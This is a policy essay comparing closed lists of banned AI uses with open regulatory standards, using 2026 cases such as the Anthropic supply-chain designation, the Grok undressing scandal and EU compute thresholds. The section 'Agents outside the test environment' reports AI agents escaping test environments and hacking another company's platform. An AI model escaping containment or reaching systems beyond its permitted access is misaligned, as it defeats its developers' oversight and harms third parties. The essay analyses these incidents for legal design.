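Export controls restrict foreign access to sensitive goods and technology. Under US rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can also count as an export. The main statute, passed in 2018, exempts the department from the usual duty to invite public comment and from the ordinary law under which judges ask whether an agency's action was reasonable and reasonably explained. A company can still argue that an action was unconstitutional, but that is much harder to win, and nineteen days is little time to bring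 a case.

On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the government. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that it did so under pressure from the administration. Commentators on the right and left concluded that the government had in effect created a licensing system. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation called the order an involuntary licensing regime. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called the framework "voluntary" in name only, and added that the administration had reportedly finished it in early August without publishing it. In October, an analysis on Lawfare also described the result as a licensing system in practice and listed many open questions about it.

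Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* goes further and suggests that the administration wanted to hurt a company it disliked. The restrictions on OpenAI are evidence against this, since OpenAI had no comparable quarrel with the government. But outsiders cannot settle the question, because the test is classified and the framework is secret. Such a system is open to abuse even if nobody has abused it.

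The episode also shows a gap in the case for closed lists. If Congress had passed an AI law with ten banned uses and nothing else, the Commerce Department could still have done the same thing. A list limits officials only if the statute also stops them from using older, broader powers for the same purpose.

### One designation, two courts

The other dispute between the government and Anthropic began with a short list of banned uses in a contract. The Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, had used Claude since 2024 under terms that barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted a contract that allowed all lawful uses. On 24 February 2026 he gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would either label it a supply chain risk or get Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act,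 which lets the government compel companies to supply it.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March, under two statutes.

Congress had written these powers in far more specific terms than "the public interest". The older statute, from 2010, defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary might "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. Before excluding a supplier, the secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress.

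Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided the case under the 2010 statute on 27 August, in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo, in which an official warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. The government didn't contest the company's evidence that it cannot access a model once the military has deployed it. The record contained no evidence that the government had considered milder measures. The day after the designation, the same official emailed Anthropic's chief executive that the two sides were "very close". Lin held that the designation went beyond the statute, punished the company for its public criticism, and denied it the notice that the Constitution requires.

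Four weeks later the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second statute, from 2018. The majority found that the department had "ample support" for seeing a national security risk of the kind the statute covers (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). It also thought that balancing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in November.

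Thayer (2026) defends the government in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that the military can't plan around a critical supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its product. That is a good reason to buy from another supplier, which Judge Lin agreed the department was free to do. The courts disagreed over whether reserving that control can also make the supplier a security risk. CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, complains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now know less about what might get them excluded.

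The secretary of war has always served at the president's pleasure, so this case shows how discretion works without an independent commission. The definition and the required findings constrained him in one court and hardly at all in the other. The two statutes aren't identical, but much of the difference in outcome seems to come from how willing the judges were to second-guess a claim of national security. A regulator of advanced AI could make such claims often.

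### What the replies are worth

Supporters of presidential control have a serious counterargument, which is that voters can hold a president accountable. Roberts wrote that when power is exercised badly, people should know whom to blame "and whom to fire". If a commission the president doesn't control bans a useful product, voters can do little about it, and the president can deny responsibility. The argument is weaker for an unpublished framework, which voters can't see, or for a president in a second term, who can't run again. A voter who likes a president's tax policy and dislikes his AI policy also has only one vote for both.

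The GDPR requires data protection authorities to act with complete independence. In 2014 the Court of Justice held that Hungary had broken EU law by cutting short its data protection commissioner's term when it replaced the office with a new authority. That new authority later fined Budapest Bank. The AI Act also requires national authorities to act independently and impartially, but the European Commission, a political body, supervises general-purpose models.

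A second reply is that an agency still has to give reasons, whoever controls it. This requirement does constrain formal decisions. In 2019 the Supreme Court blocked a citizenship question from the census because the commerce secretary's stated reason was a pretext, though the president could also fire him at will. But courts need a decision to review, so they can't review a remark on a podcast or a promise that a company volunteers, and Congress has largely exempted export controls from judicial review.

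A president can also defeat a list by not enforcing it. In April 2024 Congress passed a law against distributing TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. The law named the app, which is about as precise as a ban can be, and the Supreme Court upheld it unanimously on 17 January 2025. Three days later, Trump took office and told the attorney general not to enforce it. He kept extending the pause until a deal over the American business closed a year later. In *Slaughter* the Court repeated that the executive decides how aggressively to pursue people who break the law.

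A president can make either design stricter or weaker, though he can mostly only weaken a list, while he can also apply an open standard to new targets. Whether this is a reason to prefer a list depends on whether one worries more about an overactive regulator or an idle one.

### Limits a statute can set

A legislature that wants an open standard can still add safeguards against its misuse, and the events of 2026 show what some of the usual ones can do.

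With *required findings*, an official must state something a court can check. Judge Lin could fault the department for ignoring milder measures because the statute required it to consider them. Required findings are better at limiting what an agency does than at making it act. The three-part unfairness test limits what the FTC may ban, but the FTC also relied on it to drop the Rytr order.

*Deadlines* matter because emergency measures tend to stay in place. The Defense Department's supply chain designation of Anthropic took effect immediately and had no end date. Anthropic could ask the department to reconsider, and in June the department reaffirmed its own decision, as Miller reports in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (2026). If such an order lapsed after 90 days unless the regulator made fresh findings, the government would have to justify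 keeping it. Congress could also put an expiry date on the regulator's whole mandate. That would answer Gorsuch's worry about vetoes, since the president could keep the power only if Congress agreed to renew it.

*Published reasons* are the least burdensome safeguard. The rules for who must submit a model, how long a review takes and what happens after a failure can be public, although governments object that AI security involves secrets, and a benchmark for hacking ability may well have to stay classified. In the supply chain case the government eventually filed its entire record on the court's public docket, which suggests it could have shown the company its reasons beforehand.

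*Fast appeal* is hard to arrange. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that the 2018 supply chain statute lets a company go straight to the appeals court within 60 days. Anthropic filed on 9 March and the court agreed to hurry, but the ruling came 200 days later. In early March the department had given its staff 180 days to remove the company's products, so even a fast appeal outlasted the deadline. Whether an order applies during the appeal therefore matters more than how long the appeal takes. Judge Lin had blocked the measures before her within weeks, while the appeals court refused to pause the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judges managing military purchases during a war. A statute could settle this in advance by suspending an order during the appeal unless the regulator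 shows that waiting would be dangerous.

Congress can no longer protect the officials who make regulatory decisions, but it may be able to protect those who supply them with facts. Roberts noted that Congress may set up independent bodies to assist with its own work, and he distinguished investigating and informing from enforcing the law. By that reasoning, Congress could probably create an independent laboratory to test AI models and publish the results, as long as the laboratory couldn't ban anything. A regulator that ignored the laboratory's findings, or acted without any, would at least have to justify that in court.

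An unwilling regulator can leave a ban unenforced unless the statute lets others enforce it, such as state attorneys general or the people harmed. Illinois's law on faceprints lets the people harmed sue, so civil liberties groups were able to sue Clearview without waiting for an official to act.

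## AI capabilities the drafters did not foresee

The most common objection to a closed list is that technology outruns it. Congress found this convincing in 1914, when it left "unfair methods of competition" undefined because businesses would always think of something new. Applied to AI, the objection rests on four claims:

1. Legislators can't describe new harms in advance.
2. A list reaches only what it describes.
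3. Legislatures take too long to add to a list.
4. A regulator with an open standard would act sooner, and would act well.

The EU's experience with the AI Act provides a test of these claims. Since the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, three developments have emerged that its drafters did not foresee: chatbots that alter photographs to show people undressed, general-purpose models, and AI agents that got out of their test environments. In each case, European regulators had, or soon acquired, open-ended powers that might apply to the same events.

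### The Grok images

In the last days of 2025, users of the social network X discovered that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, would undress people in photographs. X had built Grok into the site, so anyone could ask for an altered version of a stranger's picture in a few words. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Computer Weekly reports that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number at 23,000 or more for child sexual abuse images that Grok produced and X spread.

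Article 5 of the AI Act did not clearly cover sexual deepfakes. The Act dealt with deepfakes mainly through a duty to label them, due to apply from August 2026, but a label does little to help a woman whose colleagues are sharing a fake nude of her.

Lawmakers added the new ban to an existing bill, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Commission had proposed in 2025 to simplify the Act and delay parts of it. The Council of the European Union's *Second Presidency compromise text* (2026), a draft of 12 February, has no passage on the ban between those on bias detection and certification bodies in its preamble, where the final law explains it. This suggests that national governments took up the ban later. The Parliament gave its final approval in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). The Council approved the bill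 on 29 June. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) is dated 8 July and entered into force on 27 July, and its new bans applied from 2 December.

The ban took about six and a half months to adopt and a little over eleven to take effect. That is quick for the EU, which took more than three years to pass the AI Act, but the circumstances were unusually favorable. The bill was already in progress, and it had a deadline because the rules it was meant to delay would otherwise have applied from August. Few politicians wanted to defend the product. Banning a new harm would probably take much longer if no bill were in progress or if a respectable industry were behind it.

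The problem was also probably foreseeable. In 2019 an app called DeepNude, which made fake nude images from photographs of women, attracted so much attention that its makers withdrew it within days, though copies spread. That was almost two years before the Commission published its proposal. Counting from DeepNude, the legislature took seven years to act, mostly because it was not paying attention. An open standard would have led to earlier action only if the regulator had paid more attention to the problem than the legislature did.

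### What the new items ban

Point (ba) of Article 5(1) bans selling, supplying or using an AI system that generates or manipulates realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without the person's explicit consent. Point (bb) does the same for child sexual abuse material, unless national law recognises a defence, such as one for police work or for testing a system's safeguards.

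On their own, these words would ban many general image generators, since a determined user can get such a picture out of them. A new paragraph, Article 5(1a), therefore narrows the ban. A provider (the company that puts the system on the market) breaks the law if it intends the system to make this material. It also breaks the law if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of how the system works, possible without "significant technical modification", and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. A deployer (whoever uses the system professionally) breaks the law only by using it for the purpose of making the material, so generating a nude by accident is not a violation.

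Two companies could release the same image model and get different results under this test. One runs the model on its own servers, filters requests and results, and blocks users who try to get around the filters. The other publishes the model for anyone to download, with a filter that users can turn off in a settings file. Changing a setting is hardly a significant technical modification, so the second company probably breaks the law unless the model itself refuses prohibited requests. If users first had to retrain the model on a large collection of new pictures, the company would probably be within the law. Someone will have to decide the many cases in between one at a time.

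The preamble gives companies some guidance, mentioning cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering, and acting on reports of misuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. As the state of the art improves, a system that was lawful in 2026 could become unlawful in 2028 without any amendment to the law. The EU has in effect put an open standard inside an item on a closed list. This standard resembles the duty of reasonable care that Colorado repealed before it took effect, but it covers only one narrow kind of harm.

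This provider test also partly answers the complaint of Schwab and colleagues that bans on conduct apply only after harm has occurred. An authority can act against a company for selling a system without safeguards before anyone has used it on a real victim. The preamble adds, however, that the ban should not stop companies from developing the technical ability to make or alter images.

The main explanatory paragraph in the preamble runs to about a thousand words and covers cartoons, virtual fitting rooms, mammograms, unconscious patients, and the difference between undressing somebody in a picture and adjusting the picture's contrast. This is the extra drafting work that precise rules require in Kaplow's model.

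The item still has gaps. It covers realistic depictions of intimate parts or sexual activity, and the preamble expressly excludes partly nude pictures that show neither. More than half of the images in the AI Forensics study showed people in minimal attire, so Article 5 may still leave out much of the scandal, even though lawmakers knew about it. A woman whom Grok has depicted in a bikini would have to rely on other law, such as privacy or image rights.

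### The same images under open standards

Two regulators could already apply open standards to X. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content and take proportionate steps against it. The European Commission enforces the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce "systemic" risks.

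| Date | Event | Days since 25 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January 2026 | Ofcom opens a formal investigation of X | 18 |
| 15 January | Ofcom reports that X has restricted the Grok account | 21 |
| 26 January | The Commission opens a DSA investigation | 32 |
| 8 July | The EU adopts the ban | 195 |
| 14 October | Ofcom reports that it has begun to decide whether X met its duties | 293 |
| 2 December | The ban applies | 342 |

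Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and set a deadline of 9 January, according to *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026). By 15 January X had told Ofcom that the Grok account could no longer create intimate images of people. Ofcom welcomed this but kept its investigation open (Ofcom, 2026). This is the best evidence in the episode for open standards, because within three weeks of the first pictures, and without any new law, a regulator was pressing a large company and the company was changing its product.

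Ofcom's share of the credit is less clear, because Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok the weekend before, and X was facing outrage nearly everywhere. The change was also incomplete. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters investigation in which Grok still produced sexualised images of people, even when told that those people had not consented. Ofcom did get X to fix its age checks, after finding that some unverified users could still see pornography.

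Eleven months after the first pictures, neither investigation had produced a final decision. The process takes time by design, because Ofcom must gather evidence through formal requests, issue a provisional decision and give the company a full chance to reply before making a final one. A company would want these safeguards against a regulator with broad powers, but they remove much of the speed that is supposed to justify those powers.

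Ofcom can ask a court for an emergency order against a platform, but it has told Parliament that this route is also slow. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee on 6 October, Griffiths (2026) explains that showing a likely breach takes about as much evidence as getting a full order. Griffiths, who runs Ofcom's online safety work, suggested that Parliament consider letting Ofcom itself order a company to take interim steps in urgent cases.

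The Online Safety Act also leaves some AI image generation uncovered. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that Ofcom therefore has no power to pursue the separate Grok app over illegal images it makes. According to Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms*, a chatbot falls outside the Act if its users can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search multiple websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornographic content. Ofcom can therefore pursue X for letting an illegal image spread, but may have no power over the software that made it. To fill the gap, the British government announced in January that it would bring into force an offence of creating such images, which Parliament had passed in 2025, and would ban nudification tools.

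In the EU, Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA require X to assess and reduce the risks its services create (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*). The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced an inquiry into whether X had done this before deploying Grok's functions in the EU. Vergnolle read the three annual risk reports that X had filed and found that none of them mentioned Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Like a list of banned uses, an open standard that relies on companies to describe their own risks can miss a new capability because nobody wrote it down.

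The Commission's other cases give some idea of how long the Grok case may take. It opened an investigation of Meta in April 2024 and published preliminary findings on scam advertisements on 3 December 2026, in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*. Some of the advertisements used AI-generated content to impersonate public figures who had supposedly made money from an investment. More than two and a half years after the investigation opened, Meta still has the right to reply before any decision. The Commission has fined X €120 million in a separate transparency case, and the US government says it will join Musk's challenge to that fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

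Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed the new ban or only needed to enforce existing law. That is a fair question about X, but the DSA's duties on systemic risk apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and many nudification apps are tiny. The ban covers them too. However, it does not apply retroactively to January 2026, so the Commission can punish X for the pictures that prompted the ban only under the older, more open-ended laws.

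The two laws also work poorly together. The new regulation puts the Commission's AI Office in charge of AI systems built into the largest platforms and requires it to start from each platform's own DSA risk assessment, but X left Grok out of its assessment. Officials need the company's consent to use information gathered under one law to enforce the other. If X refuses, the Commission may have to collect its evidence about Grok twice.

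### General-purpose models and systemic risk

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by what they were for. Software for ranking job applicants was high-risk, for example, and a spam filter was not. In November 2022, during the negotiations, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was not built for any one purpose. The same model could rank job applicants, write a poem or explain how to make a poison.

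Lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models late in the process (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). Negotiators reached agreement in December 2023, the duties applied from August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them only from August 2026, 44 months after ChatGPT appeared. The nudification ban took a quarter of that time. Both were amendments to a bill already under discussion, so the difference came mostly from how hard it was to decide what to require.

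Lawmakers did not try to list the dangerous things a general-purpose model might do. They wrote an open test instead. A model falls under the strictest rules if it poses *systemic risk*, which in outline means a risk that:

- comes specifically from the capabilities of the most advanced models
- has a significant effect on the EU market, because the model reaches so many people or because it could foreseeably harm health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole
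- can spread widely through the products that other companies build on the model

The Act compares a model's capabilities with those of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as the technology improves. A model that met it in 2024 may fall short by 2027, although its classification does not lapse automatically.

Because nobody could apply such a test with confidence, lawmakers added a numerical threshold. The Act presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as the quality of its training data and its number of business users. The developer of any model in the category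 must test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

The threshold gives developers notice, and the test behind it lets the Commission correct cases where the threshold wrongly includes or excludes a model. The Commission can also change the threshold by delegated act, but it cannot change the bans in Article 5 this way. The European Union confirmed this arrangement in the July regulation. The Commission's power runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects. Either can revoke the power at any time or block a particular change within three months.

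### Counting operations

California and New York set a higher compute threshold than the EU and attached fewer requirements to it. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, uses the same threshold.

Anthropic published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December 2026. In it, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He explained that better algorithms have contributed more than computing power to recent progress.

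Suppose a developer sets a new record with a model that took 8 × 10^25 operations to train. In the EU the presumption applies, because the model used eight times the threshold amount. In California it is not a frontier model, so the developer does not have to publish the safety information that SB 53 requires for each new frontier model. A large company would probably still have some duties, such as publishing a safety framework, because SB 53 applies these to any sufficiently large developer that has trained a model above California's threshold. A newcomer that had never trained a model above that threshold would have no duties under SB 53.

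The EU's lower threshold will take longer to become outdated, though perhaps not much longer. Suppose better methods cut the operations needed for a given level of ability by a factor of four each year. Matching a 2026 model that took 10^26 operations would then take 2.5 × 10^25 in 2027 and about 6 × 10^24 in 2028, which is below the EU's threshold too. The threshold would stop covering that level of ability after about twenty months. If the Commission noticed, it could lower the threshold or designate models individually, whereas the California legislature would have to pass an amendment.

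A compute threshold lets developers plan ahead because they can calculate the number of operations before training starts, while nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists. Regulators also need the developer's own count. According to Kaplan, public estimates of the computing power used to train Claude models have typically been too high, so an official who relied on them could have put a model in the wrong category.

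Kaplan also warned that a newer proposal, to regulate models by how well they predict text, would be easy to game. Such a limit would restrict Kaplan's company, but the warning fits what Yew and colleagues found about avoidance more generally. When a rule relies on a single number, companies have an incentive to improve their models in ways that number doesn't measure.

### Agents outside the test environment

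An AI agent uses other software to pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. In July 2026 *The Times* reported that an OpenAI agent had hacked another company's platform by itself. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) cites the incident. Anthropic has also disclosed incidents. At both companies, agents got out of test environments and into other systems.

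No item in Article 5 comes close to covering this. A list of banned uses assumes that somebody uses a system for the banned purpose, but here the companies were running tests and no person chose the target. Reed and colleagues describe the difficulty as a split between goals and solutions, in which the user sets the goal and the agent decides how to reach it. Most regulation holds people responsible for risks they can foresee and control, but with an agent they may be able to do neither. Gardhouse and colleagues find a similar assumption throughout the AI Act, which treats a system as having clear boundaries and a fairly stable level of risk once deployed. They conclude that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones.

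The open test fits these events better than the list of banned uses does. The Act's preamble, written by 2024, gives offensive cyber capabilities and models that copy themselves as examples of systemic risk. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which developers can follow to show that they comply, also treats loss of human control as a systemic risk. So, at least for models in the systemic-risk category, the drafters' wording fits these particular events even though they did not foresee them.

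By mid-October, the European Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Bloomberg reported on 4 December, according to Reuters, that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both as soon as December, about five months after the 22 July report in *The Times*. Only the first eleven days of that delay were unavoidable, because the Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August.

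The investigations may fail because the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before the company places it on the market. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the Act therefore does not cover the incidents. The text gives them a good deal of support if the models were unreleased. Lawmakers wanted laboratories to experiment freely, and a developer that had to comply with the whole Act before its first test could hardly develop anything.

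The stronger of two replies is that some duties clearly begin before release. A developer must notify the Commission as soon as it knows that a model will cross the 10^25 threshold, which can happen months before anyone can buy access to it. And if an agent ran on a model that was on sale, the model's developer already had duties to reduce risk and report serious incidents. The weaker reply is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that reaches a stranger's computer is in the real world, even if its developer did not intend it. But the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, which does not describe an escape well.

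Fuller's memorial truck raises the same difficulty. The exemption's drafters were presumably thinking of experiments that stay in the laboratory, and they did not specify what happens when one gets out. A court might well side with the Commission if it looked at the exemption's purpose, but it might not if it read the text literally, perhaps because the fines are high.

If the companies win on this point, the open standard will have failed for a reason people usually give against lists. The drafters had to specify in advance which activities the law covers, and they left this one out. The British law's treatment of standalone chatbots has the same defect, and so did the American net neutrality rules, which failed over the definition of an information service. Even regulators with broad discretion depend on scope provisions, which are about as closed as any list. Drafters who want an open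 standard to reach new capabilities must write its exemptions and definitions as carefully as the standard itself.

Reed and colleagues, whose project Microsoft funds, think that supervision after the event no longer manages risk when systems act autonomously, and that regulators need to step in earlier. This conclusion challenges both designs, because a list that prescribes fines and a standard that authorises investigations both mostly take effect after something has gone wrong.

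### Old wording that still fits

Some bans have covered new technology without amendment. Article 5(1)(a), on manipulation, covers systems that distort a person's behaviour and cause them significant harm, whether the system is a recommendation algorithm, a companion chatbot or a cloned voice on the telephone. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a chatbot that imitates a friend or relative to defraud somebody.

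In the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the ban on manipulation covered only "subliminal techniques", meaning influences that people can't consciously perceive. That wording would have missed most of what a chatbot does. Lawmakers widened the ban to cover manipulative and deceptive techniques before they adopted the Act.

Point (bb) takes its definition of child sexual abuse material from a 2011 EU directive, which already covered "realistic images" of a child as well as photographs of real abuse. The directive's drafters had never seen a modern image generator, but nobody had to rewrite the definition to cover one. The 2026 amendment added a duty on the company that supplies the software.

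A list of banned uses covers only what it describes, but this matters less when its items describe what happens to people than when they name a technique. The ban on scraping images of faces, for example, leaves out voices, although software can identify people by voice too.

A ban that describes an effect gives companies less notice of what is prohibited, and it might cover very little in practice even if it covers almost anything in theory.

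### Powers that regulators leave unused

The claim that a regulator with an open-ended mandate would act well also assumes that it would act at all. The FTC had authority over unfair practices for decades and for long periods barely used it. Ofcom's record on AI images before the scandal was similar. Ofcom's *Enforcement action against X (Twitter) under the Online Safety Act*, a response to a request from 7 January 2026, confirms that Ofcom had issued no notices of contravention to X or xAI. Platforms' duties on illegal content had applied since March 2025, and the technology for making fake nudes was several years old by then.

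A regulator with a broad mandate always has more possible cases than staff, and it tends to pick those already in the news. Gardhouse and colleagues add that supervising AI agents takes technical expertise and expensive institutions, which governments currently struggle to provide. Wider powers alone would not help such a regulator notice a new capability sooner.

Flexible rules can also take longer to start than bans. The same regulation that added two prohibitions to Article 5 postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, because the technical standards were late and many national authorities were not ready. Some of those requirements were due to apply from August 2026. The requirements will now apply from December 2027 for uses such as hiring and emotion recognition, and from August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, authorities will have few occasions to use Article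 82, which lets them act against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still endangers the public interest.

A bank that wants to rank its callers by anger therefore has another year before the AI Act's high-risk rules apply to it. If its supplier put the software on the market before then, the rules will not apply at all unless the design changes significantly. The GDPR, which the Hungarian authority used against Budapest Bank, applies in the meantime.

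## Lists with an open clause

Lawmakers can also combine a closed list with an open standard. Consumer and drug laws have done this for decades, often because sellers kept changing their products to stay off a list. Governments have counted some of the results of these laws.

| Design | Typical wording | How the law deals with a new use |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrative list | "unfair uses, including A, B and C" | A regulator or court decides whether it is "unfair" |
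| List with a residual clause | "A, B, C and any other use that causes serious harm" | A regulator or court decides whether it causes serious harm |
| Extendable list | "A, B, C and any use the regulator adds" | The regulator adds it to the list, and the ban applies from then on |
| Temporary listing | "the regulator may add a use for two years" | The regulator adds it, but the ban expires unless somebody makes it permanent |
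| General ban with exceptions | "all uses of this type except A, B and C" | The ban covers it from the start |

An illustrative list is easy to confuse with a list that has a residual clause. In EU competition law, the treaty forbids dominant companies to abuse their position and gives an illustrative list of four examples, such as imposing unfair prices. The Court of Justice held in 1973 that the list is not exhaustive, and in 2024 it upheld a €2.4 billion fine on Google for favouring its own shopping service in search results, a practice the list doesn't mention. Even when a company does something on the list, the authority still has to show an abuse. Under a list with a residual clause, the authority only has to show that the company did the listed thing, and it needs the general test only for unlisted conduct.

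### How courts read the open part

American courts usually read general words at the end of a list as covering only things like those listed before them. A 1925 arbitration law exempts "seamen, railroad employees, or any other class of workers" engaged in interstate commerce. When a salesman at the electronics chain Circuit City claimed the exemption, the Supreme Court ruled five to four in 2001 that it covered only transport workers.

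The same reasoning could narrow an AI law that banned emotion inference, social scoring, face scraping "and any other harmful practice". A company whose agent had hacked into someone's computers could argue that the clause doesn't cover hacking, because the listed practices are all ways of monitoring or judging people. A drafter who wants the clause to reach further should define it by the harm and state that it is not limited to practices like those listed.

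A court can also strike down the general words and keep the list. One federal law sets a minimum of 15 years in prison for people who possess a gun after three convictions for violent felonies. Its definition of a violent felony lists burglary, arson, extortion and crimes with explosives, and it also included any crime that "otherwise involves conduct that presents a serious potential risk" of injury. The Supreme Court tried four times to interpret this clause before holding it too vague to enforce in *Johnson v. United States* (2015). Judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and estimate how dangerous it was, and the four listed crimes were too unlike each other to show how much danger was enough. The Court did not object to laws that apply a phrase like "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did.

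Eight days earlier, the Court had left another residual clause in place. The Analogue Act of 1986 extends the federal list of banned drugs to unlisted substances intended for human consumption. The substance's chemical structure must be "substantially similar" to that of a listed drug, and either its effect must be similar or stronger, or the seller must claim or intend such an effect.

Stephen McFadden sold "bath salts", powders with effects like those of cocaine, to a video shop in Charlottesville, Virginia. He often labeled them with wording from the Act, such as "not for human consumption". A jury convicted him on all nine counts. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015, reproduced on FindLaw), the Supreme Court set aside the appeals court's judgment because the trial judge had not told the jury what McFadden needed to know to be guilty. Prosecutors had to prove either that he knew the law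 controlled the substance or that he knew the features that made it an analogue. McFadden also argued that a looser reading would make the Act unconstitutionally vague. The Court replied that the Act was clear, and that in any case requiring knowledge reduces vagueness.

Chief Justice Roberts agreed with the result but thought it should not be enough to know which substance one is selling. He set readers a quiz. Dextromethorphan and hydrocodone are both cough suppressants that people also take for fun, and only one is a controlled substance. (It is hydrocodone.)

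The knowledge requirement would be hard to copy in an AI law, because a company often doesn't know that its product will be harmful. But a regulator could get a similar effect by ordering the company to stop and fining it only if it continues, as the FTC generally does with unfair practices. Courts also tolerate vaguer wording when the penalty is a fine on a business than when it is prison.

### A blacklist beside a general clause

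The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 originally blacklisted 31 practices as unfair in all circumstances, such as falsely claiming that an offer is about to end. For other practices, an authority asks whether the trader misled consumers or put undue pressure on them. Even if the trader did neither, a general clause forbids practices that fall short of professional diligence and are likely to materially distort the average consumer's decisions.

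The Court of Justice applies the blacklist strictly. One item bans traders from telling people they have won a prize and then making them pay to claim it. In 2012 the Court held that requiring even the price of a stamp breaks this ban.

The blacklist also limits what national governments can ban. Belgium used to forbid most combined offers, in which a customer who buys one product gets another free or at a discount. The oil company Total gave drivers free breakdown cover when they bought enough fuel, and a breakdown company sued. In 2009 the Court held that Belgium could not forbid such offers outright, because they were not on the EU's blacklist. Authorities had to judge each offer on its facts. The directive therefore gives traders some protection as well, because an authority has to explain what is wrong with a practice that is not on the list.

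EU lawmakers left the blacklist unchanged for 14 years, then added four items in 2019, including fake reviews and the resale of event tickets that a trader had bought with bots to get around purchase limits. The twelve items they added in 2024, mostly about environmental claims and how long products last, have applied since September 2026. Authorities could already treat fake reviews as misleading, but listing them made cases easier to prove. This is close to the best approach under Kaplow's model, since lawmakers listed fake reviews once they had become common enough to justify the work of drafting a rule.

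Article 2(9) of the AI Act leaves consumer protection law in force, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive therefore already works as a residual clause for part of the Act's closed list. If a shopping chatbot falsely tells customers that a discount ends tonight, the trader commits a practice on the directive's blacklist, even if nobody suffers the "significant harm" that the AI Act's ban on manipulation requires. But the directive covers only businesses dealing with consumers, so it doesn't protect people from AI manipulation as employees or voters.

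### Keeping up with new drugs

Drug law offers better data, because police, hospitals and surveys keep records. The comparison with AI is limited because people who buy drugs want them, while a woman whose colleague makes a fake nude of her never asked for it. An AI ban should therefore meet less resistance from the people it protects. But a chemist who alters a molecule to keep it off a list of banned drugs is doing much the same as an AI vendor who relabels anger as fatigue, and software is easier to alter.

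The Analogue Act covers a new drug from the moment someone sells it, but the Justice Department considers analogue cases burdensome because each one raises "complex chemical and scientific issues" (Congressional Research Service, 2024). Some synthetic drugs may also fail the Act's similarity test, because their effects are unpredictable or resemble those of several types of drug. Officials would therefore rather add a new drug to the list than argue in every trial about whether it resembles a listed one.

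#### Temporary listing

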